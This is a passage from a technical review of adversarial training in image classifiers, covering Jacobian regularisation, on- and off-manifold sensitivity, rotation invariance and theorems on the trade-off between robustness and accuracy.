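*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested networks against both kinds of change at once. The attacker slightly rotated and shifted MNIST digits, then added an L∞ change of up to ε, with ε between 0 and 0.4. As ε grew, it became harder to train a network to withstand the combination. This agrees with the claim but supports it only weakly, because the best achievable robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker gains more freedom. It could have fallen even if the networks handled rotations and shifts as well as before.

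### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

A more general argument starts from the Jacobian. Its operator norm is the largest output movement that an input change of length 1 can cause:

‖J‖ = max over ‖v‖ = 1 of ‖Jv‖

The Jacobian discussed earlier, with rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1), has an L2 operator norm of √10 ≈ 3.16, attained when both inputs increase by the same amount.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that a version of adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the operator norm of the network's Jacobian J. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into cells and the network is exactly linear within each. If the whole perturbation ball lies inside one cell, then f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ, and the largest change in the output that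 an attacker can cause is ε‖J‖. Penalising that change therefore penalises the norm, with a weight that grows with ε. The penalty is data-dependent because it uses the Jacobian at each training image and does not apply far from the data. PGD finds the worst direction much as the power method does, a standard algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch.

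The equivalence is exact only when the ball fits within one cell and in the limit of very large attack steps. The attack must also maximise the distance between the outputs for the clean and altered images, whereas the standard attack maximises the cross-entropy loss. Roth and colleagues tested how well the result holds for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks aligned strongly with the directions of greatest stretch. Adversarial training greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values, which are its stretch factors along a set of perpendicular input directions. The adversarially trained networks also stayed close to linear across the whole training ball. Networks trained with a direct penalty on the largest singular value were as robust as adversarially trained ones when clean accuracy was matched.

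This is good support for the first half of the claim. The operator norm bounds the response to every direction, so lowering it limits the response to noise, but also to the first small step of a shift or rotation. The penalty does not trade one kind of sensitivity for another, and a network could in principle become insensitive to both. The second half could still be true for two reasons. A shift by a whole pixel usually ends far outside the ball, where the penalty does not directly limit the response. The norm also measures raw distance, so a network can lower it by shrinking all its outputs, without changing its sensitivity relative to the distance between its outputs for different images.

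*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) likewise treats a Jacobian penalty as a substitute for adversarial training and predicts that it will increase resistance to random noise. The penalty improved performance on both clean and attacked data, although the improvement on clean data levelled off as the penalty grew. A smaller Jacobian therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

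### Costly and harmless directions of defence

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly, for a simplified case, which directions a classifier can defend only by losing accuracy. The inputs are Gaussian, and a hidden weight vector, the "teacher", determines the labels, possibly with some noise. A linear classifier with weights θ learns from n examples of d numbers each, where n and d are both very large and their ratio is fixed.

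For a linear classifier, the inner maximum of adversarial training has a simple solution. The attack reduces every example's margin, which is its score in favour of the correct label, by the same amount:

attacked margin = (y θ·x − ε √(θᵀΣθ)) / √d

The matrix Σ describes how far the attacker can perturb an input in each direction. Training can shrink the loss by reducing the weights in directions where Σ is large. Tanner and colleagues show that, for small ε, adversarial training is approximately ordinary training with a penalty on √(θᵀΣθ) and its square, which is similar to the operator-norm result.

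How much label information the defence gives up depends on how the directions used by the attack relate to the teacher. If the attack mainly uses directions orthogonal to the teacher, which do not affect the label, a large enough training budget neutralises it. The attacker can then no longer cause any correctly classified input to be misclassified, so the error under attack equals the clean error. If the attack uses directions aligned with the teacher, defending them means giving up information about the label. An intermediate training budget is then best, and larger budgets give worse results.

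Tanner and colleagues also divided the inputs into blocks, each with its own variance, exposure to attack and importance for the label. With only one type of feature, the effect of the training budget on clean and robust error vanishes as n/d grows. With two equally useful blocks, one robust and one fragile, protecting the fragile block more strongly raised the clean error and left fewer correct answers that an attack could change. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a similar theorem for simplified transformers that classify Gaussian data from examples in their input. Training with a positive budget leaves extra clean error even with unlimited data, except in a special case where it only rescales the classifier's weights, which changes no predictions.

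Applied to images, this model implies that noise directions are harmless, because static has no bearing on the label. Augmentation directions should be harmless too, because they preserve the label. The harm comes from changes that carry information about the label, which the perturbation ball also contains. The claim therefore needs another premise, taken from the seventeen-number example, that a classifier which gives up fragile information falls back on features that shifts and rotations disturb. The Gaussian model cannot test that premise because it contains no augmentations, and a deep network may not behave like a linear classifier.

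### The "geometric blind spot" objection

Rajput (2026) argues in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* that PGD training suppresses the network's response only in the direction of the attack and moves the sensitivity to other directions. This casts doubt on the first half of the claim, because such training does not necessarily protect the network against noise in general.

The proof begins with ordinary training in a linear model. Each input has a signal part s and a nuisance part n, both Gaussian, and the label is

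y = w_s·s + ρ w_n·n + random error

where w_s and w_n have length 1. The nuisance helps to predict the label in the training data, even if users would prefer the network to ignore it. A predictor that leaves it out has an extra squared error of exactly ρ², so the best predictor must use it. Suppose the last part of the network, which turns the representation into a prediction, can amplify a change by at most a factor L. The representation must then respond to the nuisance direction with an average strength of at least ρ/L. This is the "blind spot" of ordinary training, a sensitivity that the loss gives no reason to remove.

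Rajput then extends the argument to PGD. The network must also classify attacked inputs correctly, so it still has to encode the nuisance. The attack follows a single direction at each input, given by the sign of the gradient, and training suppresses the network's response in that direction. Any remaining sensitivity must lie in other directions.

This extension is much weaker than the first part. The best predictor for attacked inputs differs from the best predictor for clean ones. With squared error and an L∞ budget, an attack on a linear predictor with weights v increases the size of every error by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. At a large enough ε, the best choice is v = 0, which does not respond to the nuisance. Also, once training has made the response in one direction small, PGD attacks along another, so training can reduce the response in many directions in turn, as the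 falling singular values in Roth and colleagues' networks suggest.

The index that Rajput uses to describe the redistribution is also inconsistent with the proof. The index divides the total squared response over all directions by the squared response along one of them. According to the proof, suppressing the attack direction drives the index for that direction towards 1. By the definition, suppression would instead make the index grow, because the denominator shrinks. A value of 1 would mean that the entire response lies along the attack direction.

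Rajput's measurements are more informative. They come from a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 4/255. The class-layout score is the average distance between representations of images in the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres, so lower is better. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's final representation of clean images.

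| Training | Jacobian norm | Layout score, clean | Layout score, noise of 0.2 | Accuracy of linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 2.468 | 68.2% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.892 | 67.3% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.01 | 1.276 | 2.037 | 78.8% |
| Noise matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.305 | 79.6% |

The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the Jacobian. The distance that small random noise moves the representation is proportional to this norm. Under PGD training the norm fell to about a twelfth, so the total response to noise shrank rather than just moving to other directions. Part of this fall could come from a smaller overall scale of the representation, but the layout score, which does not depend on scale, also became less sensitive to noise. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.2 worsened the score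 by 0.54 after PGD training and by 1.38 after ordinary training. The noise results therefore support the claim over the objection.

Each direction's share of the remaining sensitivity may have changed. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani separate the average response over a chosen set of directions, which they call the gain, from its distribution among those directions, which they call the shape. Suppose a network's squared response is 8 to noise and 2 to shifts before training, and 1 to each afterward. The response to shifts has halved, but its share of the total has risen from 20% to 50%. The network has become steadier under shifts, so only the weaker claim, about the ratio, would hold for it.

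The higher clean layout score after PGD training means that images of one class lie further apart relative to the distance between classes. A stronger reaction to position and angle would have this effect, but so would many other things. Rajput did not measure shifts or rotations for these networks. The score is a poor guide to accuracy. Virtual adversarial training, which attacks the network's own predictions without using the label, had a worse layout score than ordinary training, but its accuracy was more than ten points higher.

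Noise matching penalises the distance between a network's representations of an image and a copy with random noise added. It made the network steadier under noise with no loss of accuracy, as expected if defending noise directions does no harm. Most of the accuracy gain came from training on noisy copies, since a control trained on them without the penalty reached 78.7%. The gain was also measured against a weak baseline, the ordinary network. Rajput trained with PGD at a single budget, so the measurements cannot show whether the class layout gets worse as the budget grows.

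## Measurements of noise and augmentation sensitivity in adversarially trained networks

A direct test of the claim would train one architecture at several budgets, changing nothing else, and measure each network's sensitivity to random noise (G) and to shifts, rotations or colour changes (D). *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* keeps the training set-up fixed while changing the attack and the budget. A study that also measures both sensitivities across budgets is hard to find, if one exists. The closest studies measure how often a rotation changes the predicted label, or compare noise that keeps an image looking real with noise that does not.

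### Rotated and shifted images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (*Can we have it all?*, 2021) trained networks with PGD at several L∞ budgets, then rotated the test images by random angles. They measured the rate of invariance, which is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after the rotation. They repeated the test with shifts, and with shifts and rotations together. For noise, they counted the images whose label stayed the same under a PGD attack. Both measures use only the network's output, so they test the invariance reading of the claim.

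Kamath and colleagues trained the network from Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. As the budget grew, more of the network's labels stayed the same under attack, but fewer stayed the same after a rotation or a shift. The same happened with VGG-16 (an older convolutional network), a WideResNet-34 trained by TRADES, a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and a small network on MNIST. They present these results as curves, so the sizes of the changes are hard to state, but their direction matches the full claim.

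However, label changes are a crude measure of sensitivity. A changed label lowers the rate of invariance even when the rotation corrects an error, and a less accurate network has more errors to correct. A small change in the output can also change the label if the output is close to a class boundary. If adversarial training leaves more outputs close to a boundary, the rate of invariance can fall even though rotations change the output no more than before.

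Measuring accuracy on rotated images avoids the first of these problems. The table shows this accuracy, in percent, for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with test images rotated by up to 180° in either direction.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| PGD | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
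| PGD with random rotations | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| PGD first, then random rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Random rotations first, then PGD | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Both together, increased in stages | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points but accuracy on rotated images by only 0.9, which is little more than the spread reported for each figure. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* reports similar results for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 83.7% and accuracy on rotated images from 35.4% to 33.5%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 56.3% and accuracy on rotated images from 20.3% to 19.4%. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy on rotated images rose in every case, for example from 27% to 35% on CIFAR-100. If the networks had become much more sensitive to rotation, that share should have fallen.

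The test is harsh, though, because it draws rotation angles from the full circle. Only one in twelve falls within 15° of upright, and CIFAR-10 contains few upside-down objects. The claim concerns the much smaller differences in angle and position that ordinarily occur between photographs. A network could get worse at handling those while remaining equally poor at rotations of 90° or 180°.

The rows with random rotations come closer to testing the cause. If clean accuracy falls because the network has become too sensitive to rotation, training it on rotated images as well should recover some accuracy. PGD with random rotations made the network almost as accurate on rotated images as on upright ones, but clean accuracy dropped by another 25 points. Full-circle rotations are demanding, and they also lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by eight points. Because the drop was much larger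 with PGD, the two kinds of robustness seem to compete for something, perhaps the network's capacity. Increasing the rotation range and the perturbation budget in stages recovered about ten of the lost points.

Networks trained for one kind of robustness and then the other lost the first. Robust accuracy went back to zero when rotation training followed PGD training, and accuracy on rotated images fell to the level of a network that had never trained on them when PGD training came second.

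Conversely, widening the range of random rotations in ordinary training brought the class boundary closer to the test images. On MNIST, going from no rotations to the full range reduced the average L2 change needed to flip a label from about 5 to below 4, and reduced accuracy under a PGD attack of 0.3 from around 65% to 20%. This agrees with Petrini and colleagues' finding that networks with better relative stability are often more sensitive to noise.

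Networks can, however, be steady under rotation without losing robustness. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) tested convolutional networks with equivariant layers, whose internal features rotate or change scale along with the image. Without any adversarial training, these networks had much higher adversarial accuracy than standard ones, especially when they combined rotation and scale equivariance. But the rotation-equivariant networks that Kamath and colleagues used lost robustness when trained on larger rotations. The trade-off may therefore depend on whether the invariance comes from the network's design or from training on rotated examples.

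### A proof about rotations

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for artificial data, adapting the setting that Tsipras and colleagues used for clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input, x₀, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, where p is at least one half. Each of the other d inputs is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 2y/√d or −2y/√d, with the sign set by a fixed pattern. A "rotation" cyclically shifts these d inputs and leaves x₀ in place, like the central pixel of a rotated image. The attacker may change every input by up to 4/√d.

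If a classifier's robust accuracy is at least 1 − η, then

accuracy on rotated inputs ≤ η · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.6, for instance, a classifier with 60% robust accuracy can classify at most 60% of rotated inputs correctly. The attack can make the d numbers of one class look like the rotated numbers of the other, so a classifier that relies on those numbers to classify rotated inputs correctly must fail under attack.

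The same limit applies to clean accuracy, so the theorem does not show that robustness harms accuracy on rotated inputs in particular. For example, a rule that answers with the sign of x₀ is right with probability p on clean, attacked and rotated inputs, because for large d the attack cannot flip x₀, and a rotation never changes the rule's answer. The rule with the highest clean accuracy relies on the other d numbers instead. With a suitable pattern of signs and p close to one half, it gets at least 97% of clean inputs right but at most 85% of rotated ones.

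In this model, the robust rule is less sensitive to rotation than the accurate one, and it loses accuracy because it ignores many weak but useful numbers. The model resembles the reversed version of the seventeen-number example, in which the augmentation disturbs the fragile features. The invariance rates that Kamath and colleagues measured moved in the opposite direction, so their proof does not explain those measurements.

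### Objects turning in front of a camera

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) examined how networks respond when an object itself turns, which changes the side in view, unlike rotating a flat image. It introduced a tool that lets users alter a 3D scene and watch a network's output change. Three of the five machine learning researchers who tried the tool noticed that an adversarially trained network reacted strongly to changes such as zooming or rotating, and their observation prompted a measurement.

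Sietzen and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an adversarially trained one. They rendered 28 views of each of four 3D objects, using seven horizontal angles between −70° and 70°, two heights and two distances. For each combination of height and distance, they chose one reference view, took the ten classes with the highest scores in it, and measured how much those ten scores changed at the other angles. They divided the changes by the standard deviation of all the class scores in the reference view, which removed the effect of the network's overall scale.

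For three of the four objects, the scores of the adversarially trained network fluctuated considerably more. This supports the second half of the claim, and dividing by the spread of scores makes it better evidence than a count of changed labels. But four rendered objects are a small sample, and with only one training budget, the comparison cannot show a trend. The paper gives that budget as 3/255 in L2, which is probably a typo for 3, because 3/255 would be a negligible change to an ImageNet picture.

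The same two networks were also tested on photographs in which the object appears on a background chosen to cause errors. The ordinary network got 22.3% right and the adversarially trained one got 12.3%. Random guessing would get 11.1%. Changing the background preserves the label, as a shift does, so this is another meaningful change that the adversarially trained network handled worse. Part of the gap could come from its lower overall accuracy.

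### Changes on and off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, varied the strength of robust training much more finely and divided image changes into on-manifold and off-manifold changes. Realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. On-manifold changes move an image along this surface, so it still looks like real data, while off-manifold changes move it away from the surface. Random static is almost entirely off-manifold because the surface has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Small shifts and rotations are roughly on-manifold, but so are changes that gradually turn a cat into a dog.

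Srinivas and colleagues estimated the directions of the surface at each CIFAR-10 image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They split random noise into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. They measured sensitivity as the L2 distance that the network's class probabilities moved in response to a change of fixed size.

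They applied this to ResNet-18 networks trained with L2 PGD, with a penalty on the gradient, and with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the image. Each method ran at many strengths and with ten random seeds. All three gave the same sequence as the strength increased:

- Weakly robust networks are accurate, but they respond more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.
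- Bayes-aligned networks respond less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones and are still accurate. The name refers to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best one possible for someone who knows exactly how the data arise.
- Excessively robust networks have also lost much of their response to on-manifold changes, and their accuracy falls steeply.

During the first two stages, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. This strongly supports the invariance reading of the first half of the claim, since larger budgets made the output steadier under noise-like changes.

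The order of events has a simple explanation in the case of the gradient penalty. The two parts of the gradient ∇f are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_on‖² + ‖∇f_off‖²

The penalty applies equally to the on-manifold and off-manifold parts, but the ordinary loss depends on the network's answers for real images, which all lie on the manifold. Reducing the off-manifold part therefore doesn't increase the ordinary loss, while reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell the classes apart. Training removes the off-manifold part first, much as a classifier in Tanner and colleagues' model can defend harmless directions without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a proof, since a real network may not be able to adjust the two parts independently.

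They define relative off-manifold robustness as the squared response to the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the squared response to the whole. For very small noise, they prove that this ratio equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If the on-manifold part of the gradient has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 1, the ratio is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. A falling ratio means the gradient, which shows how to change an image to alter the answer, increasingly points towards realistic changes.

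In a second experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor and put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. This seems at odds with the robust ResNet-50's poor result on misleading backgrounds, but that test swaps in entirely new content, while noise on a letter leaves the letter in place.

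### Why excessive robustness does not fit the simple account

In the excessively robust networks, accuracy fell as the response to on-manifold changes became weaker, which contradicts the full claim that accuracy falls because the network responds more strongly to meaningful changes. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same answer for every image is unaffected by noise, shifts and rotations, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. A classifier has to respond to the difference between a cat and a dog, and a penalty strong enough to suppress every response will suppress that one too. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* raises a similar concern about invariance in the wrong direction.

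The curves for the middle stage are a problem for the weaker version of the claim, which says only that D/G rises. At that stage, noise sensitivity had fallen but on-manifold sensitivity had not, and the networks were still accurate. Under Petrini and colleagues' fitted formula, raising the ratio R from 0.1 to 1 should increase test error from about 6% to 20%. The formula does not seem to apply to a single architecture trained to be increasingly robust.

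The on-manifold figure averages over changes that keep the label and changes that alter it, so it can fall even when the network becomes more responsive to label-preserving changes. For example, if the squared response to a cat-to-dog change falls from 9 to 2 while the squared response to a shift rises from 1 to 3, the average falls from 5 to 2.5. Detecting this would require measuring the response to label-preserving changes separately.

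Second, Srinivas and colleagues did not divide the response to shifts by the typical distance between the outputs for two test images. If that distance shrank more than the response did, D would rise even though the raw response had fallen. This matters most for the excessively robust networks, which may give similar probabilities to all images. It matters less in the middle stage, where accuracy is still high and the outputs for different classes must therefore remain well apart.

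### Noise, fog and contrast

Natural corruptions offer another way to compare noise-like and meaningful changes. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) sorted corruptions by spatial frequency. A high-frequency change varies sharply from one pixel to the next, like static, and a low-frequency change varies slowly across the image, like haze. Sietzen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that adversarially trained networks are robust to high-frequency changes but very sensitive to low-frequency ones. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images and reduced it on images with fog or lower contrast.

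This matches both halves of the claim, on the invariance reading, if fog and contrast count as augmentation directions. Contrast is the clearer case, since changes of contrast are a common form of data augmentation. Like a whole-pixel shift, such a change can lie well outside the perturbation ball. Reducing contrast by 30% moves every value 30% of the way towards the image's average. For a CIFAR-10 image whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the L2 length of that change is

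0.3 × 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 4.2

compared with at most 1.74 for a change within the L∞ budget of 8/255. Training at that budget does not directly limit the network's response to such a change.

Averaging over corruption types can hide this pattern. Sridhar and colleagues found that average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C declined as the budget grew beyond 2/255, but this does not show whether accuracy fell on noise, fog or both. Lower accuracy in fog also does not necessarily mean greater sensitivity to it. A network that depends on broad shapes and strong contrasts may lose accuracy because fog removes them.

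The results for fog may not extend to shifts. Shifting a photograph changes it mainly along the edges of objects and textures, where neighbouring pixels differ, so high frequencies make up a larger share of the change than they do with fog. Protection against high-frequency changes might therefore help with very small shifts, even in a network that does badly in fog.

### Smooth deformations and video

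Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani directly compared responses to smooth deformations in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training or one of three forms of adversarial training (PGD, TRADES or MART). For each class of image, they calculated how strongly the last representation before the class scores responds along 32 deformation directions in each group of networks, and subtracted one group's result from the other's. They then used the directions with the most extreme differences as test deformations, or probes, on new images and on networks that had not been used to choose the probes.

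The probes separated ordinary networks from all three adversarially trained groups, with mean separation scores of 0.99 for PGD, 1.22 for TRADES and 1.14 for MART. They separated PGD from TRADES by only 0.28, and barely separated PGD from MART. In each comparison with ordinary training, the chosen probes separated the groups better than random deformations, deformations to which both groups respond strongly, and probes chosen after shuffling the group labels.

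Adversarial training therefore changes how a representation responds to smooth deformations, and different methods change it in similar ways. This is new evidence that the effect extends beyond noise. But the probes include both deformations to which ordinary networks respond relatively more and deformations to which they respond relatively less, so a high separation score does not establish that adversarial training *raises* the response. The comparison is also between training methods, not budgets. It does not yet support either version of the claim, but applying the same technique to networks trained at increasing budgets could test both.

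Video contains many meaningful changes at once, as objects and cameras move. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, followed the representation from frame to frame. If xₜ is the representation of frame t, the step between two frames is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

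Earlier experiments had found that human perception straightens natural videos, meaning that the steps from one frame to the next point in more similar directions in perception than in the raw pixels. Harrington and colleagues tested whether networks do the same, mostly using the layer just before the classification layer.

Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a subset of ImageNet, the ordinary networks produced the most curved paths. Curvature fell as the budget rose in L∞ training. L2 training produced the straightest paths, but the size of its budget made little difference. Most adversarially trained classifiers made the path straighter than it was in the pixels, while the ordinary networks made it more curved.

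A network could react more strongly to motion and still have a perfectly straight path, so straighter paths do not imply lower sensitivity. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight line and have zero curvature, as do (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), although the steps are ten times as long. Networks designed to be steadier under shifts did not straighten videos in the way that adversarially trained ones did, so curvature evidently measures something other than sensitivity to shifts.

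Harrington and colleagues' second measure bears more directly on the claim. They recorded how much the probability of the correct label varied during each clip in a large set of online videos. It varied less for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3 than for the ordinary one. Natural motion therefore disturbed the robust network less, which points against the claim.

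Sietzen and colleagues found greater fluctuation in a robust ResNet-50, probably with the same training budget. Two differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Neighbouring video frames are usually similar, while the rendered objects turned by up to 93° from the reference view. The video measure also used raw probabilities, which makes an uncertain network look steadier. If one network's probability for the correct class rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the second appears three times as steady, although both rose by half.

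### Information that the representation retains

If the retention reading is right, an adversarially trained network keeps information about the noise in its representation. One way to look for this information is image inversion, which searches for an image with nearly the same representation as a given target. The resulting image shows which features of the target the representation depends on.

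Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, applied inversion to the layer before classification. They used networks trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. The search begins with a seed image s from a different class and changes it by gradient descent to reduce

‖f(s) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂

where x is the target and f gives the representation. For ordinary ImageNet networks, the final image looked almost exactly like the seed. An almost invisible change had been enough to give it the representation of a different object. For networks trained at a budget of 3, the final image contained recognisable parts of the target. When the target was a fish, its fins and texture appeared, but the dark background did not.

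The search succeeded on the ordinary networks without visibly altering the picture, so their representations must respond strongly to faint, noise-like changes. The robust networks' representations respond much less to such changes, so the search has to add real content. This supports the invariance reading for the representation as well as the output. It also shows that the robust representation does not retain everything, since it could match the fish without matching its background. We cannot tell from the examples whether the network has become more sensitive to shifts without checking how precisely the recovered fins reproduce the position and angle of the originals.

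Terzi and colleagues (2020) reached a compatible result in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. They found that adversarial training reduces the Fisher information that a representation contains about its input. Fisher information is the quantity behind Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's d′², so a lower value means that small input changes, including noise, are harder to detect from the representation.

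Yet images are easier to recover from these representations, which also transfer better to new tasks with a linear classifier. The findings are consistent because Fisher information measures sensitivity to tiny changes, while inversion and transfer depend on larger differences between images. A representation can be insensitive to noise and still encode much about shape and texture. Terzi and colleagues also describe a trade-off between transfer and accuracy on the original task, so a network with lower clean accuracy may still keep more of the information that is useful for other tasks.

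Klabunde and colleagues' results give another reason to measure the representation and the output separately. As the budget grew, robust networks agreed with each other less often in their predictions for normal images, although on ImageNet their representations became more alike. Replacing the final layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained linear layer raised agreement above that of ordinary networks, with some loss of clean accuracy and robustness. Some of what changes with the budget therefore happens in the final layer, and measuring G and D at the layer before it could miss that part.

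### Larger images

The on- and off-manifold measurements cover only CIFAR-10. For larger images, Srinivas and colleagues used an indirect measure, the similarity between each network's gradient and the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more realistic. On CIFAR-10, this similarity rose through the weakly robust stage, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. It also rose with robustness on ImageNet. On ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, where they also trained excessively robust networks, both the similarity and the accuracy eventually fell. The three stages therefore probably exist for larger and more varied datasets, but nobody has shown that noise sensitivity falls before on-manifold sensitivity on those datasets.

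Kamath and colleagues also tested networks on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. The rate of invariance under rotations and shifts again fell as the training budget rose, in ResNet-18 at budgets up to 4/255 and in DenseNet-121 at budgets up to 8/255. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to 32-pixel images, although these results share the weaknesses of counting changed labels.

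The same L2 budget allows a smaller typical change per colour value in a larger image. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so an L2 budget of 3 allows a typical change of 3/√150,528 per value, or about 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 1 allows 1/√3,072 per value, or about 4.6/255. By this measure, the strongest CIFAR-10 training in Klabunde and colleagues' study was more than twice as strong as their strongest ImageNet training, although its L2 budget was smaller.

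The relative size of a pixel shift also depends on image width. A one-pixel shift moves the object by 3% of the width in a CIFAR-10 image, but by less than half a percent in a 224-pixel image. A fair comparison would shift the larger image by seven pixels.

Some effects of robust training may not carry over between datasets, even when the images are the same size. Klabunde and colleagues found that the representations of different networks became more alike with larger budgets on ImageNet, according to all four similarity measures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, as on CIFAR-10, only one of the four showed a significant trend. The number of classes or the amount of training data must therefore also matter, and a trend in G or D on CIFAR-10 could depend on them too.

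## The view that robustness gives up predictive but fragile features

Clean accuracy could also fall without any change in how a network responds to shifts and rotations. Many of the patterns that help a network recognise a ship may be so faint that an attacker can make them indicate another class without exceeding the budget. A network that has to withstand the attack would then have to stop relying on these patterns, which would leave it with less evidence about unaltered pictures too. A larger budget would let the attacker alter more patterns in this way, so the network would lose more accuracy. In the strongest version of this view, some loss is unavoidable with any training method and any amount of data.

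### A theorem about one strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved the strong version for the artificial data that Kamath and colleagues later adapted to rotations. In the original data, the strong number x₁ again equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, but each of the d weak Gaussian numbers has variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak number has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The sign of x₁ matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier has to rely on the weak numbers to reach more than 95% accuracy.

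An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak number from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak numbers then look exactly like those of the other class, and the sign of their average is right only 0.13% of the time. Because x₁ is always 1 or −1, the same attack hardly affects it.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the test budget is at least 2η, then

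robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

The bound comes from inputs in which x₁ and the weak numbers indicate different labels. In clean data, these are the 5% of inputs where x₁ is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak numbers. Under attack, they are the 95% where x₁ is right, so it should follow x₁. The inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier follows x₁ equally often in both. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these inputs, because a fifth of 5% is its full 1% of errors. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. The limit is 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and zero at 100%.

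Using x₁ alone is the best compromise, giving 95% for both clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers and a slightly larger η, adversarial training produces this rule, while ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%.

More data would not remove the conflict, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the data distribution. The conflict depends on three assumptions. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, since with p = 1 the sign of x₁ would classify every input correctly, with or without an attack. The budget must be large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. And the input must contain no other reliable evidence that survives the attack. The strong feature here is sometimes wrong by chance, so accuracy falls even without the kind of augmentation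 that made the strong feature wrong in the earlier seventeen-number example.

All the weak features in this model become useless at about the same budget, so clean accuracy drops once and then stays level. The gradual decline on CIFAR-10 would require features of many different strengths. Linear classifiers trained on MNIST are consistent with this explanation. The robust classifier gave no weight to features whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, while the ordinary classifier used even very weak ones. When Tsipras and colleagues let an ordinary classifier use more of the weak features, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

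### Training on fragile features alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a claim about real images. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

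It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker can make:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

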